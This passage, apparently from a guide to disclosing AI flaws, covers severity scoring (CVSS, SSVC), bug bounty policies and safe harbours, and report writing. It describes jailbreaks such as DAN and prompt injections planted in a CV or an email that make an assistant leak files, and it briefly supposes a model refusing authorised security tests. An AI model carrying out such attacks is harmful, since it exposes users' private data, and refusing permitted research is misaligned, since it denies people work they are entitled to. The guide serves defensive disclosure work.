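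The average also gives every compromised account equal weight. Many of the 60 users might only have to change some passwords, but a journalist's source could lose a job or go to prison. The 1.5 journalists' accounts could expose up to 225 correspondents, an unknown number of whom are confidential sources. Scoring severity is a separate step, but the provider can prepare for it by estimating the risk to journalists on its own. A press freedom group that knows how often journalists receive such emails could improve the 5% guess far more than another hundred tests of the assistant could.

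## Scoring severity and deciding what to fix first

A developer that receives ten valid reports in a week can rarely fix everything at once, so it has to judge how much damage each flaw could do (severity) and how soon it should act (priority). A severe flaw may be able to wait if almost nobody can reach the affected system, while a modest one is urgent if attackers are already using it.

### How CVSS calculates a score

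The most familiar measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit. The base score combines exploitability (how easily an attacker can use the flaw) with the flaw's impact on confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the system running).

DAN, for example, is a jailbreak in which the user persuades a chatbot to play a character that ignores its rules. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated it under CVSS 3.1, which they describe as the most used version although 4.0 is newer. A rating consists of eight answers, written as a string of abbreviations called a vector. The vector for DAN begins with AV:N, because its attack vector is "network", and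 the full set of answers is:

| Metric | Answer | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere online | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no special access | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
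| Scope (S) | Unchanged | The damage stays within the vulnerable component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | Low | Some information leaks | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | The attacker can alter some data or output | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | The system keeps running | 0 |

The score follows from the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

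Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] = 2.514

Base score = 3.887 + 2.514 = 6.401, which becomes 6.5 because CVSS always rounds up

A score of 6.5 is "medium", the label for 4.0 to 6.9. Scores from 7.0 are "high" and those from 9.0 "critical".

If an attacker can use the flaw to damage something beyond the vulnerable component, the scope is "changed". The score then uses a different impact formula and multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, capping the result at 10.

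### What the score leaves out

The CVSS calculation is exact, but its inputs can be arbitrary for an AI system. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also rated PAIR, a method that generates jailbreaks automatically. Its vector differs from DAN's only in its high integrity impact, which raises the score to 8.2. Both attacks make a chatbot produce output it should refuse, and CVSS provides no obvious way to decide how much each one harms "integrity".

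The score also doesn't depend on what the chatbot produces. A jailbreak that yields a rude joke could have the same vector as one that yields instructions for making a poison. The poison could kill people who have never used the chatbot, but their deaths would not count as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The recruitment tool's leak, in which text hidden in a CV makes the model reveal other applicants' files, fits CVSS better. If the attacker can submit the CV online and obtain every file, the score is 7.5. But if a rater decides that a recruiter must first ask the tool for feedback, the attack requires user interaction and the score falls to 6.5. DAN also scores 6.5, even if it produces only a joke while the leak exposes medical histories.

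The tool's other flaw, ranking women below equally qualified men, would probably score 0, even if the tool rejected women for years because of it. The formula gives a 0 to any vulnerability that doesn't let an attacker steal data, alter it or stop the system.

Ordinary software has a similar problem. A flaw in some Medtronic insulin pumps let an attacker trigger a dose of insulin, yet its CVSS score was only 5.3, while a flaw in a company's financial software scored 8.8. The pump flaw scored lower partly because the attacker had to be nearby and the attack was complex, but the formula had no term for the danger to the patient.

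FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says the base score measures a vulnerability's technical characteristics, assuming a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances and for changes over time. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that version 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. Version 4.0 also adds supplemental metrics, including one for safety, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* says these do not change the score. An organisation can still account for physical safety when it adjusts the score for its own circumstances.

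### Different priorities for different organisations

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) helped develop an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organisation answers a few questions about a vulnerability and follows a decision tree to a recommended action. Suppliers, deployers and coordinators have separate trees because they do different work. CERT/CC's *Enumerating Decisions* points out that a supplier may be choosing which vulnerabilities to fix, while a deployer is choosing whether to install an update that fixes several at once.

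CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* gives suppliers four possible priorities:

- **Defer:** do not work on a fix at present.
- **Scheduled:** develop a fix during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** take people off other projects to develop a fix, and release it when it is ready.
- **Immediate:** use all available resources to release a fix as quickly as possible.

Suppose the vendor of the recruitment tool and one of its customers both assess the leak. The customer, an employer, accepts CVs only from a few recruitment agencies. They could answer as follows:

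| Question | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No, but the method is public | No, but the method is public |
| How useful is it to an attacker? | "Efficient" | Not part of this example |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No (counted under usefulness) | No |
| How much control or information does it give? | Partial | Not part of this tree |
| How exposed is the system? | Not part of this tree | Controlled |
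| How badly could it hurt people? | Significant | Medium |
| **Priority** | **Immediate** | **Scheduled** |

The researcher has not published the attack, but prompt injection is a well-known method of exploitation, which counts as a public proof of concept. The attacker has to prepare and submit each application by hand, so the attack is not automatable, but a successful attack reaches a large collection of valuable files. Together, these make the flaw "efficient", the middle of three levels of usefulness to an attacker. The technical impact is partial because the attacker can read applicants' files but cannot control the whole tool.

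The employer's answers match an example in CERT/CC's *Using SSVC*, where a public proof of concept, controlled exposure, no automation and medium human impact lead to "scheduled". The questions in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* cover usefulness instead of automation, so an organisation should check which version of the decision tree it is using.

Both priorities can be right, because the vendor has to consider the applicants of all its customers, while this employer has restricted who can submit a CV. The employer can also stop the tool from reading old applications without waiting for the vendor. *Enumerating Action Priority*, from the Software Engineering Institute, notes that if such a mitigation lowers the priority to "defer", the deployer may not need the eventual fix. This is useful for AI flaws, many of which never get a complete fix.

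Changing one answer can move the priority by two levels. If the vendor judged the harm to people to be minimal, the priority would fall from "immediate" to "scheduled". If there were also evidence of real attacks, it would be "out-of-cycle", the level in between. The vendor should therefore record the final priority and the evidence behind each answer, such as the estimated number of applicants exposed.

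A coordinator has to consider organisations other than its own. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* offers a decision tree for this, with four outcomes in rising order of urgency: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The outcome depends on the state of exploitation, whether attacks can be automated, the technical impact, how much essential work depends on the product, and the effect on public well-being. Harm to well-being includes physical injury to a system's users, according to CISA's *SSVC Calculator*.

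The last two answers, on essential work and public well-being, can outweigh alarming technical ones. *SSVC.pm* (2026), a guide to software that runs these decision trees, gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in a widely used logging program. Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, and attackers are exploiting it, can automate the attack, and gain total control. But if the effects on an organisation's essential work and on public well-being would be minimal, the result is Attend, one level below the top.

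### When there is no attacker

SSVC takes more account of people than CVSS does, but most of its questions still concern attackers. If the vendor assesses the biased ranking with SSVC's supplier decision tree, it has to answer that nobody is exploiting the flaw, and that the flaw is of little use to attackers and gives them little control. Even if the vendor says the harm to people is significant, the result is only "scheduled", so women would go on losing jobs until the next regular maintenance.

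If the vendor treated the six months of harm as equivalent to active exploitation, the same tree would give "immediate". But CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises organisations not to change the questions or their definitions, so that teams mean the same thing by them. Organisations may choose different priorities for the same answers. It is therefore better to add a rule before the tree that the developer should act immediately if a flaw is already causing serious harm, with or without an attacker. The developer could suspend the rankings on the first day, even if retraining the model takes months.

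### Whether raters agree

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a test of an early version of SSVC in which six analysts assessed nine software vulnerabilities, once as suppliers and once as deployers. They all had the same information about each case. The developers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two raters:

| What the analysts decided | Kappa |
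|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.807 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| System exposure | 0.480 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.146 |
| Impact on safety | 0.122 |
| Supplier's priority | 0.226 |
| Deployer's priority | 0.295 |

The analysts largely agreed on whether anyone was exploiting a vulnerability but not on how badly it could hurt people. This may be partly because safety and mission impact each had five options, while exploitation had three. The final priorities still varied a lot. For at least one vulnerability, two analysts playing the deployer chose priorities two levels apart, such as "defer" and "out-of-cycle".

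Other analysts might agree less than the six in this test, since five of them had written SSVC and most of them had worked as coordinators at the same centre. None of the test cases involved an AI system. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the test, including clearer advice on safety, but did not repeat it with the new descriptions. SEI has called SSVC's decision trees hypotheses that need empirical testing before anyone can consider them fit for use. CVSS is not clearly better, since CERT/CC observes that analysts using it don't normally agree closely either.

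Whether fixing the recruitment tool's leak is "scheduled" or "immediate" depends on how the vendor answers the safety question, which the analysts agreed on least. The vendor could ask two people to answer it separately and write down their evidence before comparing notes, as the analysts did in the test. One of them should be someone who knows the people at risk. A careless answer can also cost the finder money if the company ties its bounty to severity.

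### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan ran an early test of how well these systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning, and scored all 56 with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, originally from Microsoft, averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating, from a software security organisation, multiplies the likelihood of an attack by its impact.

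Three AI systems did the rating: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three sets of ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. The results varied little:

- **CVSS:** 55 of the 56 attacks had "network" as their attack vector, and none affected availability. The 16 extraction and inference attacks, which try to recover training data or other private information, shared just two vectors.
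- **DREAD:** every attack scored between 5.6 and 8 out of 10.
- **SSVC:** 47 attacks received the priority "immediate".

A developer who has to treat 47 of 56 problems as immediate still doesn't know where to start. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, and their results do show that several scoring questions are nearly useless for ranking such attacks. For example, the question of whether an attack comes over a network doesn't help rank attacks if almost all of them do.

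But low variation alone does not show that the scores are wrong. The study had no independent measure of which attacks were worse, so nobody can tell how much the scores should have varied. It also rated techniques from research papers instead of flaws in particular products, and the danger of a prompt injection depends on what the product can do. SSVC's questions about impact and exposure would ordinarily distinguish between products. Averaging three ratings also tends to remove extreme values, which makes scores look more alike.

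The ratings have further problems. GPT-4o confused how easily an attacker could discover a flaw with how much researchers knew about it. Llama treated "user interaction" as interaction by the attacker. Perplexity's assessments of the same attacks changed when it used another scoring system in a separate conversation.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan corrected some of these mistakes by asking the models leading questions, so the final ratings partly reflect the researchers' own judgment. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, they asked it for different ones, and it changed three of its answers. This is a particular problem because the study measures variation, and the request created some of it.

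Mansour Bahar and Wazan also checked the method on nine software vulnerabilities that people had already rated, the same nine as in the SSVC test. The models reproduced the full CVSS vector for seven but the full set of SSVC answers for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan regard the ratings as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain why a vulnerability was no longer under active attack, but not why the models changed its technical impact from total to partial. The models may also have done better on CVSS because they had seen the published scores during training, an advantage they would not have with a new AI flaw.

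Four of the 56 printed CVSS scores are also wrong: recalculating them from their vectors with the official formula gives different results. For example, two jailbreaks have the same answers as DAN except that the scope is changed and integrity is unaffected. Their printed score is 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8. Another has a printed score of 5.4 that should be 3.7. Anyone who receives a CVSS score should ask for the vector and recalculate the score, which takes a few seconds with an online calculator.

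The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A developer can use a model to draft answers and point out missing evidence, but three models can agree and still make the same error. Before relying on the models' ratings, the developer should compare them with independent human ratings of AI flaws that the models have not seen.

### Severity schemes made for AI

Microsoft has adapted its severity guide, known as a "bug bar", for AI flaws rather than using the categories for ordinary software. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early supplement for staff who triage security problems in machine learning. Microsoft (2023) announced three new categories for AI vulnerabilities to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing severity.

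One category, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let an attacker change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. The hidden text in the CV fits this description well. Microsoft treats the classification as a guideline and also considers how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. This gives its engineers room for judgement, but outsiders may not be able to predict the final rating.

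OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* offers a standard way to quantify security risks across many kinds of AI system, with a focus on language models and cloud services. A company could use such a score to compare products from different suppliers, whereas Microsoft's guide covers reports about Microsoft's own products. A common score would still need clear definitions, or two suppliers could rate the same flaw differently.

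Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that a severity scheme for AI should measure, among other things, misinformation, biased or harmful output, loss of trust, the sensitivity of the training data and how often an attack succeeds. Measuring the success rate would improve on CVSS, in which "attack complexity" can only be low or high. The measure should also account for repeated attempts, since an attacker may need a jailbreak to work only once.

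They also recommend adding more levels to some questions so that scores vary more. This could make a scheme less reliable, since the SSVC analysts agreed least on the questions with the most options. More variation helps only if it reflects real differences between flaws, since random scores would vary too. Before adopting a new scheme, a developer could have several people separately score the same 20 past reports. If they disagree about which five to fix first, the definitions need more work.

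## What AI companies accept, protect and pay for

Many AI companies publish a policy that sets out what outsiders may test and how to report a flaw. A company that also pays for valid reports runs a bug bounty. It is best to read the policy before testing anything, because a finder who breaks its rules can lose both the reward and the company's promise not to sue. The right column of this table gives the rules of the public bug bounty that Anthropic updated in May 2026:

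| Part of the policy | What to look for | Anthropic's public bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which products and types of flaw the company accepts | Flaws in infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) |
| Forbidden actions | Which tests would break the rules | Attacking other people's accounts, deceiving staff, disrupting the service, keeping any data |
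| Safe harbour | What the company promises, and who judges the finder's conduct | No legal action, if Anthropic decides that the finder acted in good faith |
| Publication | When the finder may tell others | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Payment | What the finder must supply | Steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration; only the first report earns a reward |

If the email assistant's provider had similar rules, the researcher could open two accounts, fill one with invented messages and send it planted instructions from the other. If the assistant forwarded the invented messages, this would prove the leak without exposing anyone's real mail. Trying the attack on a stranger's inbox would break those rules, even if the researcher deleted everything afterwards.

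Scope also influences whether people look for a flaw. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 159 people who hunt for software flaws to rate 54 factors that earlier participants had listed. Scope mattered most when they chose between programmes, and their biggest difficulty was poor communication, such as slow replies and disputes over severity. They mostly hunted for ordinary software flaws, but if a company excludes AI flaws, fewer people will probably look for them.

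### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. The companies come from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. The lists cover developers of models, AI applications and the tools for building them, but not companies that just put a chatbot on their website.

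Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw, not even an email address for security problems. Another 21 gave only a contact address or form. About 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These policies were also more complete than the others:

| Part of the policy | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
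|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| When the company will respond | 65% | 31% |
| Rules for testing | 73% | 39% |
| Types of flaw the company rejects | 79% | 41% |

Companies with well-developed policies are probably also the ones that have considered AI flaws, which would explain why policies that mention AI tend to protect researchers. Adding a sentence about AI does not itself make a company protect them.

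Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies accepted or rejected each type of AI flaw. Some of the results were:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission for | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
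| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, so a few new policies could change the proportions considerably. But companies clearly preferred flaws they could describe in ordinary computer security terms.

The email assistant's leak is a prompt injection, and four of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection rejected it. The leak also gives a stranger access to private messages, and all nine policies that mentioned access to data accepted it. The researcher should therefore begin the report with what the attacker obtains and then explain the technique.

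A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI flaws. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent on AI, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Yet Cursor had fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on a user's computer. Only seven companies explicitly refused reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

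The survey's figures are slightly inconsistent. Piao and colleagues counted 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI, but they also counted 46 that accepted AI reports or directed them elsewhere and seven that refused them, which makes 53. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main findings.

Of the 33 bug bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine generally paid more for AI flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI flaws than for other flaws.

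### Why companies reject jailbreaks and false answers

The most common reason for excluding an AI flaw, given by eight companies, was that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Seven said the behaviour was expected of a language model. Five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

Google gave two reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason is unconvincing when the output can hurt someone else, such as a fake sexual picture of a classmate.

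Piao and colleagues compare chatbots with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting spelling because the text is abusive. The comparison favours the companies, because it suggests that they may simply face higher expectations than other software makers. But a spell-checker only corrects what its user has written, while a chatbot can supply abuse or dangerous knowledge that the user could not have produced alone.

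That flaws are hard to fix is also a weak reason to refuse reports. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its separate AI programme, describe abuse risks as often "inherent to product features". Google kept the features and added protections to limit abuse on a large scale. Reports can show where those protections are needed. Piao and colleagues point out that these companies are in effect selling products they admit they cannot fully fix, and compare this to the software industry's habit of releasing products and securing them later.

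The case against paying for every hallucination report is better, since companies would learn very little from most of them. Piao and colleagues, who do not ask for such payments, recommend that companies set up a separate channel for safety problems, monitor trends, and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm.

The harms that reach the public show the need for such a channel. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving companies they surveyed. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. Security attacks and systems that were not capable or robust enough together accounted for 29%, and loss of privacy for 11%.

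The database probably overstates the gap, because misinformation attracts news coverage, while a company can fix a security flaw without anyone outside hearing about it. Even so, a policy limited to security would exclude many of the problems people have noticed.

Academic research did not fill this gap either. Like the companies' policies, the papers that Piao and colleagues examined focused on technical attacks such as model extraction and data poisoning. This is partly because the sample came from four computer security conferences.

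Companies were also slow to respond to some of this research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the survey explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Companies may have accepted some of these reports earlier under their general security rules.

### What the largest developers pay for

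At the time of the survey, OpenAI sent reports about AI safety to a separate channel that paid nothing. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions.

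An attack in which planted text hijacks a user's agent must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The email assistant's leak would not qualify, because it worked in only 30 of 100 attempts. Yet an attacker who sent the same message to 1,000 people using the assistant could expect to get private messages from about 300 of them.

The rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it measures danger poorly. It may also encourage finders to refine an attack until it works often enough to earn a reward. If an attack's success rate is near the threshold, the finder needs many attempts to show that it qualifies, because a flaw that works 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 50% to 69%, which is reasonable evidence that the flaw meets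 the rule.

Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that produces rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. Google (2023) used a similar test, excluding harmful answers already available online. The test makes sense for a single fact, but a model can also collect scattered facts and explain how to use them, which a search engine may not do as well.

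OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some dangerous jailbreaks through programmes that researchers must apply to join. Both look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats.

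Anthropic's participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy is sensible for a method that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it also means that other developers may not learn of a jailbreak that works on their models too, and that outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic fixed it.

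The agreement is stricter than the rules of Anthropic's public bounty, where the company asks finders to coordinate the timing of publication and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. A researcher who wants to publish should compare the two sets of terms before applying.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI assistant, Copilot, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A complete report of a critical flaw earns $12,000 if Microsoft classes the flaw as information disclosure and $8,000 if it classes it as inference manipulation. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much. If a leak fits both descriptions, Microsoft pays only the higher amount, so it helps to document both the planted text and the stolen data.

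Microsoft does not normally pay for a prompt injection that affects only the person who carried it out. It also does not pay for problems with a model's content, though a finder can still report these by selecting "AI derived harm" on the submission form.

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* are unusually strict about publication. Finders must keep a flaw confidential until Microsoft has fixed it, then wait another 30 days before releasing details that would help attackers. A finder who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix becomes ineligible for a reward. Since many AI flaws are never completely fixed, a finder who accepts these terms could wait indefinitely to publish. Finders who intend to publish on a fixed date can expect not to be paid.

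Google's AI programme pays most for flaws in products it calls flagship, including Search, Gemini and Gmail. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in these products, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, so finders should check Google's current rules. One panel reviews each report and applies whichever of Google's reward tables pays more, so the finder doesn't have to guess whether a flaw counts as abuse or a security problem.

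None of these programmes clearly pays for the recruitment model's bias against women. OpenAI might make an exception for such a flaw, but it asks for a direct path to "user harm" and a specific remedy. The women the model ranks too low are not its users, and retraining a model is not a simple repair. Some other companies do invite tests for bias. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, gives finders a sample query for testing its AI.

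### What a promise not to sue covers

A finder may break the law or a contract without intending harm. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. A company's terms of service may also forbid jailbreaking, and the company can then close the account of a finder who does it or take legal action.

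A safe harbour can remove only some of these risks:

| Risk to the finder | Does the company's promise help? |
|---|---|
| The company sues over access to its system | Yes, if the finder followed the policy |
| The company sues over a breach of its terms of service | Yes, if the promise covers those terms |
| The company closes the finder's account | Only if it has promised not to |
| Another company sues because the test affected its system | No, though the first company could confirm that the finder acted in good faith |
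| A prosecutor brings criminal charges | It cannot prevent them, though written permission may help the finder's defence |

The fourth risk is easy to overlook with AI agents. If the email assistant can also book flights, a test might send false bookings to an airline that has not agreed to take part. The assistant's provider cannot give permission on the airline's behalf. When finders test connections between OpenAI's agents and outside tools, OpenAI requires them to follow the other companies' terms.

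The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy offers some reassurance, but it is not a law, and it defines such research as testing for security flaws, so someone who examines a recruitment model for bias might not qualify. Some tests also carry legal risks that no company can waive, because knowingly generating certain images is illegal in some places even for research.

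Some evidence suggests that researchers have reason to worry. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. In a copyright case, OpenAI alleged that the *New York Times* had hacked its system when the newspaper examined what the model would reproduce.

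It is harder to know how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with other researchers in the field. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up such work for fear of the consequences.

Even a written safe harbour can leave a finder unsure whether they are protected. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic still reserves that discretion in its 2026 bounty policy, although it says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows the rules.

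Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes reports of jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models from the vulnerabilities it covers. Someone who finds a jailbreak can therefore report it, but has no clear promise that covers the testing needed to find it. The safest course is to describe the planned test to the company and get written permission before starting.

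### A safe harbour designed for AI

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, the company would:

- treat research that follows its disclosure policy as authorised access
- make no claim that the researcher unlawfully circumvented its technical protections
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

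The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise them, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore an account if the owner had been doing good-faith research. It would also promise not to block research merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies. Both commitments would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage rules forbid, including bias and jailbreaks as well as security flaws.

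Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people do, not on who they say they are. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud people would have broken the rules and could not claim protection. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a company often has to decide within minutes whether to suspend the account of a user who is asking for malware.

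They suggest two ways to make that decision fairer. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, give them special access and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but let an independent body review appeals. Advance approval would interrupt less research, but a company might choose only friendly partners, and researchers without an institution could struggle to get access. Appeals are open to everyone, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

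OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the AI-related policies they surveyed. This is also encouraging, but the figure includes any policy with a safe harbour clause, even one that protects only research into ordinary security flaws and lets the company decide who acted in good faith.

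### What new state laws leave out

Lawmakers could protect researchers more firmly than a company's promise does, but recent US state bills have not done so. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the security research advocacy project Disclose.io examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose duties on large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for people who use an AI model in authorised security research.

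Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly. Most of them require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks involving their models. The thresholds are very high. California's law, for example, concerns more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But a developer trying to prevent such an attack may make its model refuse any request that looks like hacking. The model could then refuse to write planted emails for a researcher's authorised test, even though the law does not forbid the test.

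Disclose.io presents this as an inference. Developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed, so it would be hard to tell how many refusals the new laws had caused.

Connecticut's law comes closest to separating researchers from attackers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has allowed, so an authorised test is not a cyberattack. But the developer can still refuse the researcher's request or close their account.

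## Writing the report and sending it to those who can act

Imagine a recipe app with an AI assistant that can halve a recipe and convert it to metric units. A user in Leeds notices that when the assistant does both at once, it sometimes forgets to halve the salt. The user could send the company one line: "Your AI ALWAYS gets the salt wrong, fix this urgently." An analyst would probably try a recipe or two on the website, get correct answers and close the case. A better report would let the analyst see the fault too:

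| Field | Weak report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | "Your AI" | Assistant in app version 4.2; underlying model unknown |
| Access route | Missing | iPhone app, free account, new chat each time; no failures in 40 attempts on the website |
| Location and time | Missing | Leeds, UK, metric units; 3 June 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Steps to reproduce | Missing | Paste one of the four attached recipes and type "Halve this and use grams". For the soup, the salt should fall from 12 g to 6 g, but it often stays at 12 g |
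| Success rate | "ALWAYS" | 18 failures in 40 attempts, ten per recipe; all 40 answers attached |
| Harm | "Urgent" | Food twice as salty as intended; nobody known to have fallen ill |
| Affected parties | Missing | People who cook in metric units and those they feed, including anyone on a low-salt diet |
| Prior publication | Missing | Not published; sent to nobody else |

### Why the recipient needs each field

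The analyst needs the version and access route to know what to test. Here they also help narrow down the cause, because the fault appeared often in the phone app but never on the website. It probably comes from something specific to the app, such as the instructions it gives the model. The user doesn't know whose model the app runs on and is right to say so, since a guess could send the company to the wrong supplier. FLARE-AI, the reporting form designed by Longpre and colleagues, has an "unknown" option for this reason. If the product shows a session identifier, a code for one conversation, the finder should include it so that the developer can look up the conversation in its logs.

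The reporter's location matters because an analyst in California might see cups instead of grams and never trigger the fault. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the reporter's country to meet legal obligations, particularly under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

The steps should include the exact input, what the system should have done and what it did instead. The analyst can then use the failure rate to decide how long to keep trying. If the assistant fails 45% of the time, five attempts give about a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. The finder should also explain what counted as a failure, since one person might count 7 g of salt as an error and another might attribute it to rounding.

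The recipient uses the description of the harm and who is affected to decide how urgent the report is and which team should handle it. For example, a privacy team might handle a leak, while user support handles the salt case. Prior publication affects the deadline, because a company can't expect to fix a flaw quietly if the method is already on social media. Recipients and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

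### What judges rejected at DEF CON

The trial that Cattell and colleagues planned for DEF CON 32 took place in August 2024. There, 495 participants wrote 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel from the model's safety programme judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

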